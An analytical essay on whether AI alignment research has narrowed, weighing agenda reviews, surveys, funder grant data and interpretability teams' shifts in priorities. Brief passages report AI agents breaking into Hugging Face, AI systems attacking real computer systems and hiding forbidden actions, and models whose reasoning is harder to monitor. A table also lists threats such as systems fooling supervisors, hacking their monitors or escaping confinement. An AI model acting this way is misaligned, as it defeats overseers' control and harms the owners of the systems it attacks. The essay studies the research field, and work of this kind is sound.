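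Forum posts matter most for theory, because some theorists publish little anywhere else. A study limited to peer-reviewed papers will underestimate the size of their agendas or miss them. The early shallow reviews probably had the opposite bias, toward work posted on forums. The 2024 review made a special effort to find researchers who don't post there, but reports that it probably still missed a good deal of academic work. Some of the apparent broadening since 2023 may therefore come from adding conference papers to the reviews.

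### Asking the researchers

A survey can show whether researchers think their field has neglected something. AE Studio surveyed about a hundred alignment researchers in 2024. Few thought current research was on track to solve alignment before AI reached human-level generality. That suggests they were dissatisfied with the existing agendas, but it doesn't measure how varied those agendas are. Someone could believe that the field has a healthy range of ideas and that none of them will work in time.

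With a hundred randomly chosen respondents, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. AE Studio's respondents were volunteers, which is a bigger problem than sampling error. If theorists make up 10% of the field but are three times as likely as others to answer, they will be 25% of the sample, and theory will look much more popular than it is. AE Studio also had a stake in the answers, since its research programme is to find and test neglected approaches.

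Surveys of which approaches are neglected also go out of date quickly. The editorial in the 2023 review suggested, with low confidence, that mechanistic interpretability probably had enough people, when about 80 worked on it. The 2024 estimate was over 100, with another 10 to 50 on sparse coding, which had become a separate entry.

Arb Research also quotes an account of convergence from the theorist Abram Demski. For about a decade, he felt that research partners in AI safety tended to drift apart as their tastes diverged. Then, over one spring, he and his usual colleagues seemed to arrive at "a shared space". His account is a good description of how agenda convergence feels to a researcher, but it concerns one small circle. Demski welcomed the change because the conversations had become more useful to his research.

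### Different topics, shared assumptions

Agendas with different names can depend on the same beliefs. Inoculation prompting means asking a model to misbehave mildly during training, so that it doesn't learn to treat small lapses as permission for large ones. Inference-time steering means changing a model's internal activity while it runs. The methods have little in common, but *Inference-time* (2025) and *Inoculation prompting* (2025), two pages on the 2025 list's website, use exactly the same words to explain why each might work. The shared explanation assumes that language models may scale up to human-level AI, that progress will be fairly smooth, that deception is hard for a model without practice, and that models learn roughly human concepts.

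If models turned out to be good at deception from the start, that would undermine both agendas. But the identical wording comes from the reviewers, who wrote one explanation for a whole family of methods. Researchers who use those methods may have other reasons for them.

Most of the work under the three largest headings tests, changes or examines the AI models that exist now. Some researchers may study today's language models without expecting future systems to resemble them, because no other capable systems are available for experiments. But if a very different kind of AI replaced these models, many of the results might not carry over. One small agenda, high-actuation spaces, which had seven outputs in 2025, starts from that possibility. Its researchers argue that tools for reading or steering a neural network will fail if later systems run on something else, and they are looking for a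 way to describe goals that doesn't depend on what a system runs on.

Assumptions about the difficulty of alignment vary more. The reviewers labelled 62 of the 74 agendas by the situation they are meant for. Of these, 25 are for an average case, in which models' written reasoning is honest and dangerous abilities arrive late, 18 are for a worst case, in which models seek power and hide their intentions well, and 19 are for something in between. The labels are guesses, but they are evidence against the idea that everyone in the field assumes alignment is easy.

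*Orthodox Problems* (2025), from Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, classifies the agendas by which of 13 possible obstacles to safe AI they might help overcome. An agenda can appear under several obstacles.

| Obstacle | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligent system could fool its human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are hard to specify | 24 |
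| A system could hack the software that monitors it | 13 |
| Systems with different goals may all seek power and resources | 8 |
| A confined system might escape | 8 |
| Agents have reasons to resist correction | 6 |
| Six other obstacles combined | 14 |

The first three obstacles account for 62% of the entries, and the Simpson effective number is 6.6 out of a possible 13. These figures make some obstacles look more neglected than they are. One of the bottom six obstacles, the risk that a rival releases an unsafe system first, is largely a matter for policy, which the reviewers left out. Resistance to correction is a technical problem well within their scope, so its six agendas are better evidence of a gap, although six could be enough if one of them is right.

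### What has changed since 2022

Researchers are publishing more alignment work than they did in 2022, some of it on subjects that didn't exist then. The size of the increase is uncertain because each list came from a wider search than the one before. The number of agendas listed stayed almost level from 2023 to 2024, then rose when the reviewers reorganised the list, so the evidence doesn't establish that the number of distinct agendas has grown.

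Changes in the agendas' shares of the field are even harder to establish. In 2024, 15 of the 47 agendas (32%) came under theory, which then included work on cooperation. In 2025, the theory section and the new section on many systems or people also contained 15 agendas between them, but these made up only 20% of a longer list. The share fell largely because the reviewers had divided evaluations and interpretability more finely, so the fall doesn't show that theory was being crowded out.

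The lists can't rule out a real decline in theoretical work either. Fifteen entries could represent the work of fifty people in one year and twenty in the next. To find out, someone would need to label the work from every year since 2022 with the same list of agendas, draw samples of the same size from each year, and count the people as well as the papers. Arb Research has published its code and about 3,300 candidate links, which would be a good start for 2025. The earlier years would need an equally thorough search.

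## Whether funders have narrowed the alignment agenda

Many alignment nonprofits depend heavily on one funder, so funders could have narrowed the field. Critics still have to show that funding has made alignment research less varied.

### The case that they have

*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues studied four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. In their opening example, a student joins a university club and learns which problem matters by reading the books and forums its members discuss. She takes a job building language models, then reads papers on the same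 forums about how to make the models safer.

Funding can strengthen this loop. Ahmed and colleagues point to the Future Fund, the grant-making arm of FTX's foundation. Many of its grants expanded the community and its influence. Members have since moved into companies, universities and policy organisations, so advice that seems to come from several independent institutions may come from people with much the same training.

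This is a plausible account of how funders could produce agreement, but Ahmed and colleagues didn't set out to measure the range of research. They also draw coarser distinctions within the field than most alignment researchers do. Interpretability and agent foundations look alike when compared with work on present-day discrimination, because people in both worry about powerful future systems. But researchers can agree that only one problem is serious and still try many ways of solving it.

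Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the related complaint that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, leaving behind academia's problems but also some of its strengths, such as criticism from people outside one's social circle.

The theorist John Wentworth thinks the field has narrowed in a more damaging way. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares most safety researchers to a man who lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows when nobody can check its answers, realises she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge, and soon has some small results. Funders can see Bob's results but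 can't easily tell whether they make a catastrophe less likely, so they keep paying him.

Selection at grant renewal could change a field quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 newcomers split evenly between a hard problem and a tractable one. At each renewal, 80% of the people on the tractable problem have results, compared with 30% of those on the hard one, and everyone without results leaves. The tractable problem then has 73% of the remaining researchers after one renewal and 88% after two. Ten funders would produce the same selection effect as one if they all renewed grants on this basis.

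Wentworth mainly blames recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, rather than funders. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He thinks its clubs attract fairly typical science students, whereas the core problems require roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist. He also thinks many newcomers flinch from the hardest problems before any funder sees their work.

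Wentworth assumes that most researchers are avoiding the hard problems, and says he is not trying to convince people who disagree. He also accepts that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. Alice may even have made the right choice by Kitcher's reasoning, because a method that gains little from extra workers is a poor use of them. Her departure harms the field only if she, or someone who would have joined her, could eventually have made progress. Wentworth believes such people exist, and cites the physicists he met at a theory conference. His judgement deserves some weight, but other experienced researchers think debate and interpretability are valuable.

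People who failed to get grants could help answer this question, but there is little testimony from them. Some forum writers have discussed whether Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had blacklisted groups close to the rationalist movement, the online community where many alignment ideas began. Others thought it had too few technical grant-makers and too few exciting projects to choose from. A researcher without a grant can't easily tell which explanation applies to her. She may not have a rejection letter, since Manifund reports that Coefficient usually finds grantees through its own research rather than applications.

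### The funders' defence

Open Philanthropy started funding AI safety in 2015, when the field was small. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* says the funder focused at first on building institutions and helping people enter relevant careers. As with malaria, it may be fair to compare today's field with a much smaller one rather than with an equally large one that has more funders.

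AI control is the best example of the agenda widening. Coefficient Giving supported Redwood Research, which pioneered it, and researchers at the UK AI Security Institute now do similar work. Control adds the kind of variety that matters most because, unlike many older agendas, it doesn't depend on researchers succeeding in giving a model good goals. Others also want this work. OpenAI, for example, brought Redwood in to investigate after OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood was then running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient.

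Coefficient also backed Theorem, which develops ways to prove that AI-written code is correct. Many of the other successes it highlights involve measuring AI or training people. It paid for Cybench and LAB-Bench, which test models for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for Epoch AI's data on AI progress. It also supported BlueDot Impact, whose online courses have trained more than 4,500 people. These grants may have been excellent, but a benchmark for hacking skills doesn't add an idea about how to align a model.

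Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical proposals shows its research preferences more clearly. *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* (2025) describes plans to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 research areas in five categories. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, so submitting an unusual idea took little effort.

But Open Philanthropy favoured some of the 21 areas over others. It put a star beside its favourites and a dagger beside those where it would set a high bar, and it encouraged anyone choosing between areas to avoid the daggers and ideally pick a star. Four of the five areas in adversarial machine learning, the study of attempts to make models misbehave, had stars. These included jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its rules) and tests of control methods.

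A funder could use such marks to move researchers away from crowded topics or to attract everyone to the same few. The result depends on what they would have studied anyway. Mancuso and Broström's Swedish study suggests that established scientists wouldn't change topics much, but a student choosing between two ideas might well pick the starred one.

The areas also share a rationale. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025) argues that AI could keep improving steadily without spectacular breakthroughs, and notes that many developers expect human-level AI within a decade. This is a good reason to study current language models, but if this view is wrong, several of the 21 areas could fail together.

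Peter Favaloro, who makes technical grants at the funder, offered a simpler explanation for what it didn't fund. He wrote that a shortage of grant-makers had limited its technical work. He added that when his colleagues looked for opportunities they were missing, they found surprisingly few that were both excellent and ready to fund. This is evidence that good proposals weren't piling up unread. However, people rarely develop a detailed proposal for work they think nobody will support, and reviewers may not recognise an excellent idea in an unfamiliar subject.

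A shortage of staff at a funder can also narrow a field, even if no policy calls for it. For a time after November 2022, Open Philanthropy had only one person whose main job was funding technical research. Even if that person was open-minded, no colleague in the same job was there to notice what they missed.

### Did 68% go to evaluations?

The estimate that 68% of Open Philanthropy's technical grant money went to evaluations and benchmarks comes from a post on the forum LessWrong, *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024). It covers only part of 2024. The author took the funder's public list of grants on risks from advanced AI, removed the policy grants, and sorted the rest by subject, mostly judging by their names. The remaining grants totaled $28 million, so 68% is about $19 million.

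Most of the evaluation money came through one call for benchmarks of language models, and an Open Philanthropy grant-maker confirmed in a comment that this call accounted for much of the year's technical grantmaking. The estimate therefore reflects one decision more than a settled preference. Even so, with 68% of the money on one subject, the Simpson effective number of subjects can't exceed 2.2, however varied the other grants were.

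The post's figures for everything except evaluations are more worrying for defenders of the funder.

| Year | Technical grants other than evaluations ($m) |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 62.1 |
| 2023 | 43.4 |
| 2024 (projected) | 10.8 |

The projection, which appears to scale up about ten months of grants to a full year, implies that technical grants for work other than evaluation fell 83% in two years. That fall explains much of evaluation's 68% share. If the other grants had stayed at their 2022 level, the same evaluation grants would have made up only about a quarter of the total.

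The analysis also leaves out a separate programme through which Open Philanthropy paid for much of its training and field-building. If that programme had spent, for illustration, $20 million on technical training, the share for evaluations would drop to 40%. Sorting grants by name can also hide their purpose. "Control evaluations" would probably count as evaluations, although researchers use them to test whether a safeguard works.

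The $19 million is about 11% of the $168 million that Coefficient later reported for 2024, though the larger figure covers the whole year and more kinds of work. The 68% is not a share of all safety funding, and it does not describe the funder today.

Nobody seems to have published a similar breakdown for 2025 or 2026. Coefficient's record grant to Resolution is more than eight times the sum behind the 68%, so the mix has probably changed a lot. A critic who repeated the 2024 breakdown with the public database would miss that grant.

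The fall in other grants is also a rough test of how much the field depended on them. If many agendas had relied on this money, some should have disappeared, but the number of agendas in the annual reviews barely changed between 2023 and 2024. Other funders may have stepped in, or grantees may still have been spending older multi-year grants. The reviews also wouldn't show agendas that shrank without disappearing.

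Concentrating on evaluations was also odd because, as a commenter pointed out, government AI safety institutes were already focusing on them. A philanthropist who wants to broaden a field would usually do better to fund what governments neglect.

### When funders arrived or left

#### FTX in 2022

FTX's bankruptcy in November 2022 removed a large funder, the Future Fund, for reasons unrelated to alignment research, which makes it the cleanest natural experiment among these events. If the Future Fund had been supporting agendas that no other funder favoured, those agendas should have shrunk more than others. Its surviving grantees should also have moved towards the priorities of the remaining funders.

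Ahmed and colleagues report that the community was "still going strong" after the fund dissolved, but a community can thrive while losing some of its agendas. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have replaced the lost funding for technical research, since its grants outside evaluations fell by 30% the following year. The first annual review of agendas appeared only in 2023, so it can't show what the field looked like before the collapse. The cause of any change is also hard to isolate, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and many people changed their research plans in response.

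The Future Fund's grant list would still be a good place to start. Someone could compare what its technical grantees worked on two years later with the work of similar people whom other funders supported.

#### Good Ventures in 2024

In 2024 Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main backer, stopped funding several kinds of work. If this narrowed alignment research, people in the affected areas should have left or changed subject more often than similar researchers elsewhere. No one appears to have made this comparison. Much of the affected work also seems to have been community-building or policy rather than technical research, so the withdrawal is a weak test of whether alignment agendas narrowed.

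Open Philanthropy may have unintentionally influenced the agenda through rumour. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser complained that he was meeting more and more misconceptions about what his team there did and didn't fund. Researchers who wrongly believe that a subject is off limits may drop it, and the funder's records would show only that nobody applied.

#### Britain's Alignment Project from 2025

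The UK's Alignment Project gave alignment researchers a public body to apply to for funding. If existing funders had been shutting out good ideas, the project should have received strong proposals on neglected subjects, perhaps from people new to the field. If good ideas were scarce, it should have received much the same proposals as other funders. The applications would therefore be more informative than the list of winners. Some of the project's money comes from AI companies and philanthropies, so it doesn't judge proposals fully independently.

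Another British programme, Safeguarded AI, puts public money into an unusual agenda through the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the programme's teams, which include specialists in formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system behaves as specified, and in category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. The reviewers' estimate of staff working on guaranteed-safe AI, the agenda closest to this programme, rose between 2023 and 2024, though perhaps partly because they had merged two entries. The mix of specialists is still a good sign that a funder with different priorities can bring in other disciplines.

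#### New money in 2026

Coefficient's share of philanthropic giving to AI safety seems likely to fall in 2026. If its dominance has been narrowing the field and the new funders have different priorities, research should gradually become more varied.

Early signs are mixed. The OpenAI Foundation describes its programme on AI resilience as support for "practical technical solutions", which doesn't seem aimed at theorists. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's tool for training models. The company lists directions it finds promising, such as strengthening a model's defensive skills more than its offensive ones, but says the list is deliberately incomplete. The credits limit the range of research more than the list does, because a mathematician who doesn't train models has no use for them.

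Other newcomers do add variety. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is a new nonprofit led by cryptographers and researchers from other fields. They want to define safety precisely, design systems that provably have it, and identify which guarantees are impossible. This is close to what Wentworth asked for, but with cryptographers instead of physicists. Coefficient Giving has also issued an unusually open call, *Project Tailwind* (2026), for founders to take on unsolved problems "that no one owns".

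Having more funders may provide less protection than it seems, because so much of the money depends on AI companies. Stan reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Anthropic has since done so. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading companies lost, say, 80% of their value within two years. He suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn, two of the largest individual donors, are also heavily exposed to AI. In such a crash, several funders could cut their grants at once, with much the same effect as a cut by one dominant funder. Researchers would find it hard to learn from the crash whether funders had narrowed the agenda, because company hiring would change at the same time.

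### Other reasons alignment might converge

Language models gave alignment researchers something to experiment on. Before these models, researchers who worried about an AI system deceiving its supervisors mostly had to reason about it or build toy examples. Now they can test systems that people use every day. If this ability to experiment is the main cause of convergence, researchers who never had a philanthropic grant should have moved towards language models too. The rise of language models at the AI conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied fits this prediction. Alignment philanthropists pay for very little of that research, so their preferences can't explain the rise. These funders may have made alignment researchers switch faster than others, but measuring that would require the same figures for alignment research alone.

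A job at a leading AI company pays far more reliably than a series of grants, so people who hope for one have good reason to learn the skills these companies hire for, such as running experiments on language models, whatever a foundation prefers. Companies can also choose among theories. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who is racing to build human-level AI and consults two safety experts. One thinks alignment is incompatible with the race. The other's views, loosely read, leave room for it, and the company adopts a simplified version of them. Wentworth offers no evidence that this happened at a particular company, but some employers have probably favoured the more convenient expert.

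Training programmes may spread mentors' interests in the way Holman and Bruner's simulation suggests. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* reports that MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, trains more than 100 people a year. By the reviewers' 2024 estimates, only 13 people in total worked on control, the learning-theoretic agenda and brain-like safety. One year's trainees could therefore greatly enlarge a small agenda or reduce its share of the field, depending on which mentors take part.

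Mentors' influence on research topics isn't fully separate from funders' influence, because Open Philanthropy pays for MATS and several similar programmes. The funder helps decide how many people enter the field, and mentors help decide what they work on. To tell the two influences apart, investigators could compare trainees' later topics with their mentors' work and with the funder's other grants. If mentors matter more, trainees of the same mentor should work on similar topics even when different funders later support them.

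Researchers also change what they work on because of what they have learned, or think they have learned. Agent foundations lost much of its standing after its main promoter, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, became deeply pessimistic about solving alignment in time. Many people took this pessimism as a judgment against the whole approach. A funder that withdrew from agent foundations afterwards might have been following opinion in the field rather than shaping it.

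### Anthropic's interpretability team changes course

Companies can redirect research without a grant-maker's involvement. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted attention from a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully toward work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons are mostly about current models, which increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. People who monitor only the written reasoning may therefore miss something important. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its earlier models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they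 knew were forbidden. Anthropic needs people who can find out why and explain it to the public.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) describe giving up ambitious reverse-engineering for problems on which they can measure progress. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presented case studies that had persuaded him to make the change. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, but that Nanda considers its most ambitious version probably dead.

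Two rival companies with separate budgets therefore moved the same way within about a year, and neither depended on philanthropy. They may have learned the same lesson from their results, and they may also have influenced each other, since these researchers read each other's work. Companies also have their own reasons to prefer research that produces useful results soon, and a team that investigates its employer's accidents has to consider the employer's needs when it plans its work.

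It isn't clear that interpretability has become narrower. Lindsey's team has shortened its time horizon but also taken up new ways of describing how models think. DeepMind's team says it chooses problems by comparative advantage. If every team did that, and their advantages differed, they would work on different problems.

The companies may also have moved too soon. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), challenges the evidence that full understanding is so difficult. Earlier researchers had found single neurons that responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many concluded that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily, so nobody could study a network without first untangling it. Cammarata argues that much of the confusion in InceptionV1, the image model behind this view, came from ordinary design problems and weak tools. Almost none of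 the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after later design improvements, with no change in the model's size or training data.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds up, two leading teams reduced their work on full understanding just as it was becoming more feasible. The field would be lucky that Cammarata's employer, the interpretability company Goodfire, was still supporting that work. Kitcher's argument favours this kind of persistence.

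### How alignment differs from drug and military research

| | Drug companies | Military agencies | Alignment philanthropists |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the funder wants | Sales of its own products | Military usefulness, and sometimes prestige | Less risk from AI, as the funder understands it |
| How tightly it specifies topics | Very tightly, since it often designs the trial | From ONR's broad fields to descriptions of a product | Mostly through its choice of grantees, sometimes with a list of favourite topics |
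| Researchers' other options | Public grants, though they may need the drug owner's permission | Few in the 1950s, more since | Company jobs for some, very little for others |

Coefficient has no product to sell, so it has less reason than a drug company to bias research results, though it could still bias the choice of questions. Some newer funders have incentives more like a drug company's. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI, which gives it a reason to avoid questions that could embarrass the company. This incentive isn't evidence that the foundation has avoided such questions.

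The Office of Naval Research is the funder most like Coefficient in the freedom it gives grantees. Both mainly choose people and broad subjects, so their grantees may feel free even if other researchers have nowhere to apply. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals was more specific, but it left applicants more room than the Air Force topics that described the product a company should make. The Air Force's open competitions had better results than those topics, which is some reason to be hopeful about calls like Project Tailwind, although many of the firms in those competitions had something to sell elsewhere and few alignment researchers do.

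The largest difference is in researchers' outside options, which vary by agenda. Someone who loses a grant for interpretability or evaluations may be able to continue similar work at an AI company. A theorist who studies the mathematics of agents has fewer such options. A dominant funder could therefore narrow alignment research even if it treated every agenda alike. Suppose it stops supporting 20 interpretability researchers and 20 theorists. If 15 of the interpretability researchers and 3 of the theorists find another way to continue, the theorists' share of the group falls from 50% to 17%.

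Company jobs keep people in the field, but not always on the question they came with, because an employer can change what its interpretability researchers do, as Anthropic has done. Open Philanthropy's other technical grants fell between 2022 and 2024, which offers a good opportunity to study this. An investigator could follow everyone whose grant ended in those years and record who stayed in alignment, who paid them, and whether they kept their agenda. If outside options matter as much as this comparison suggests, the theorists should have left or changed subject more often than the rest.
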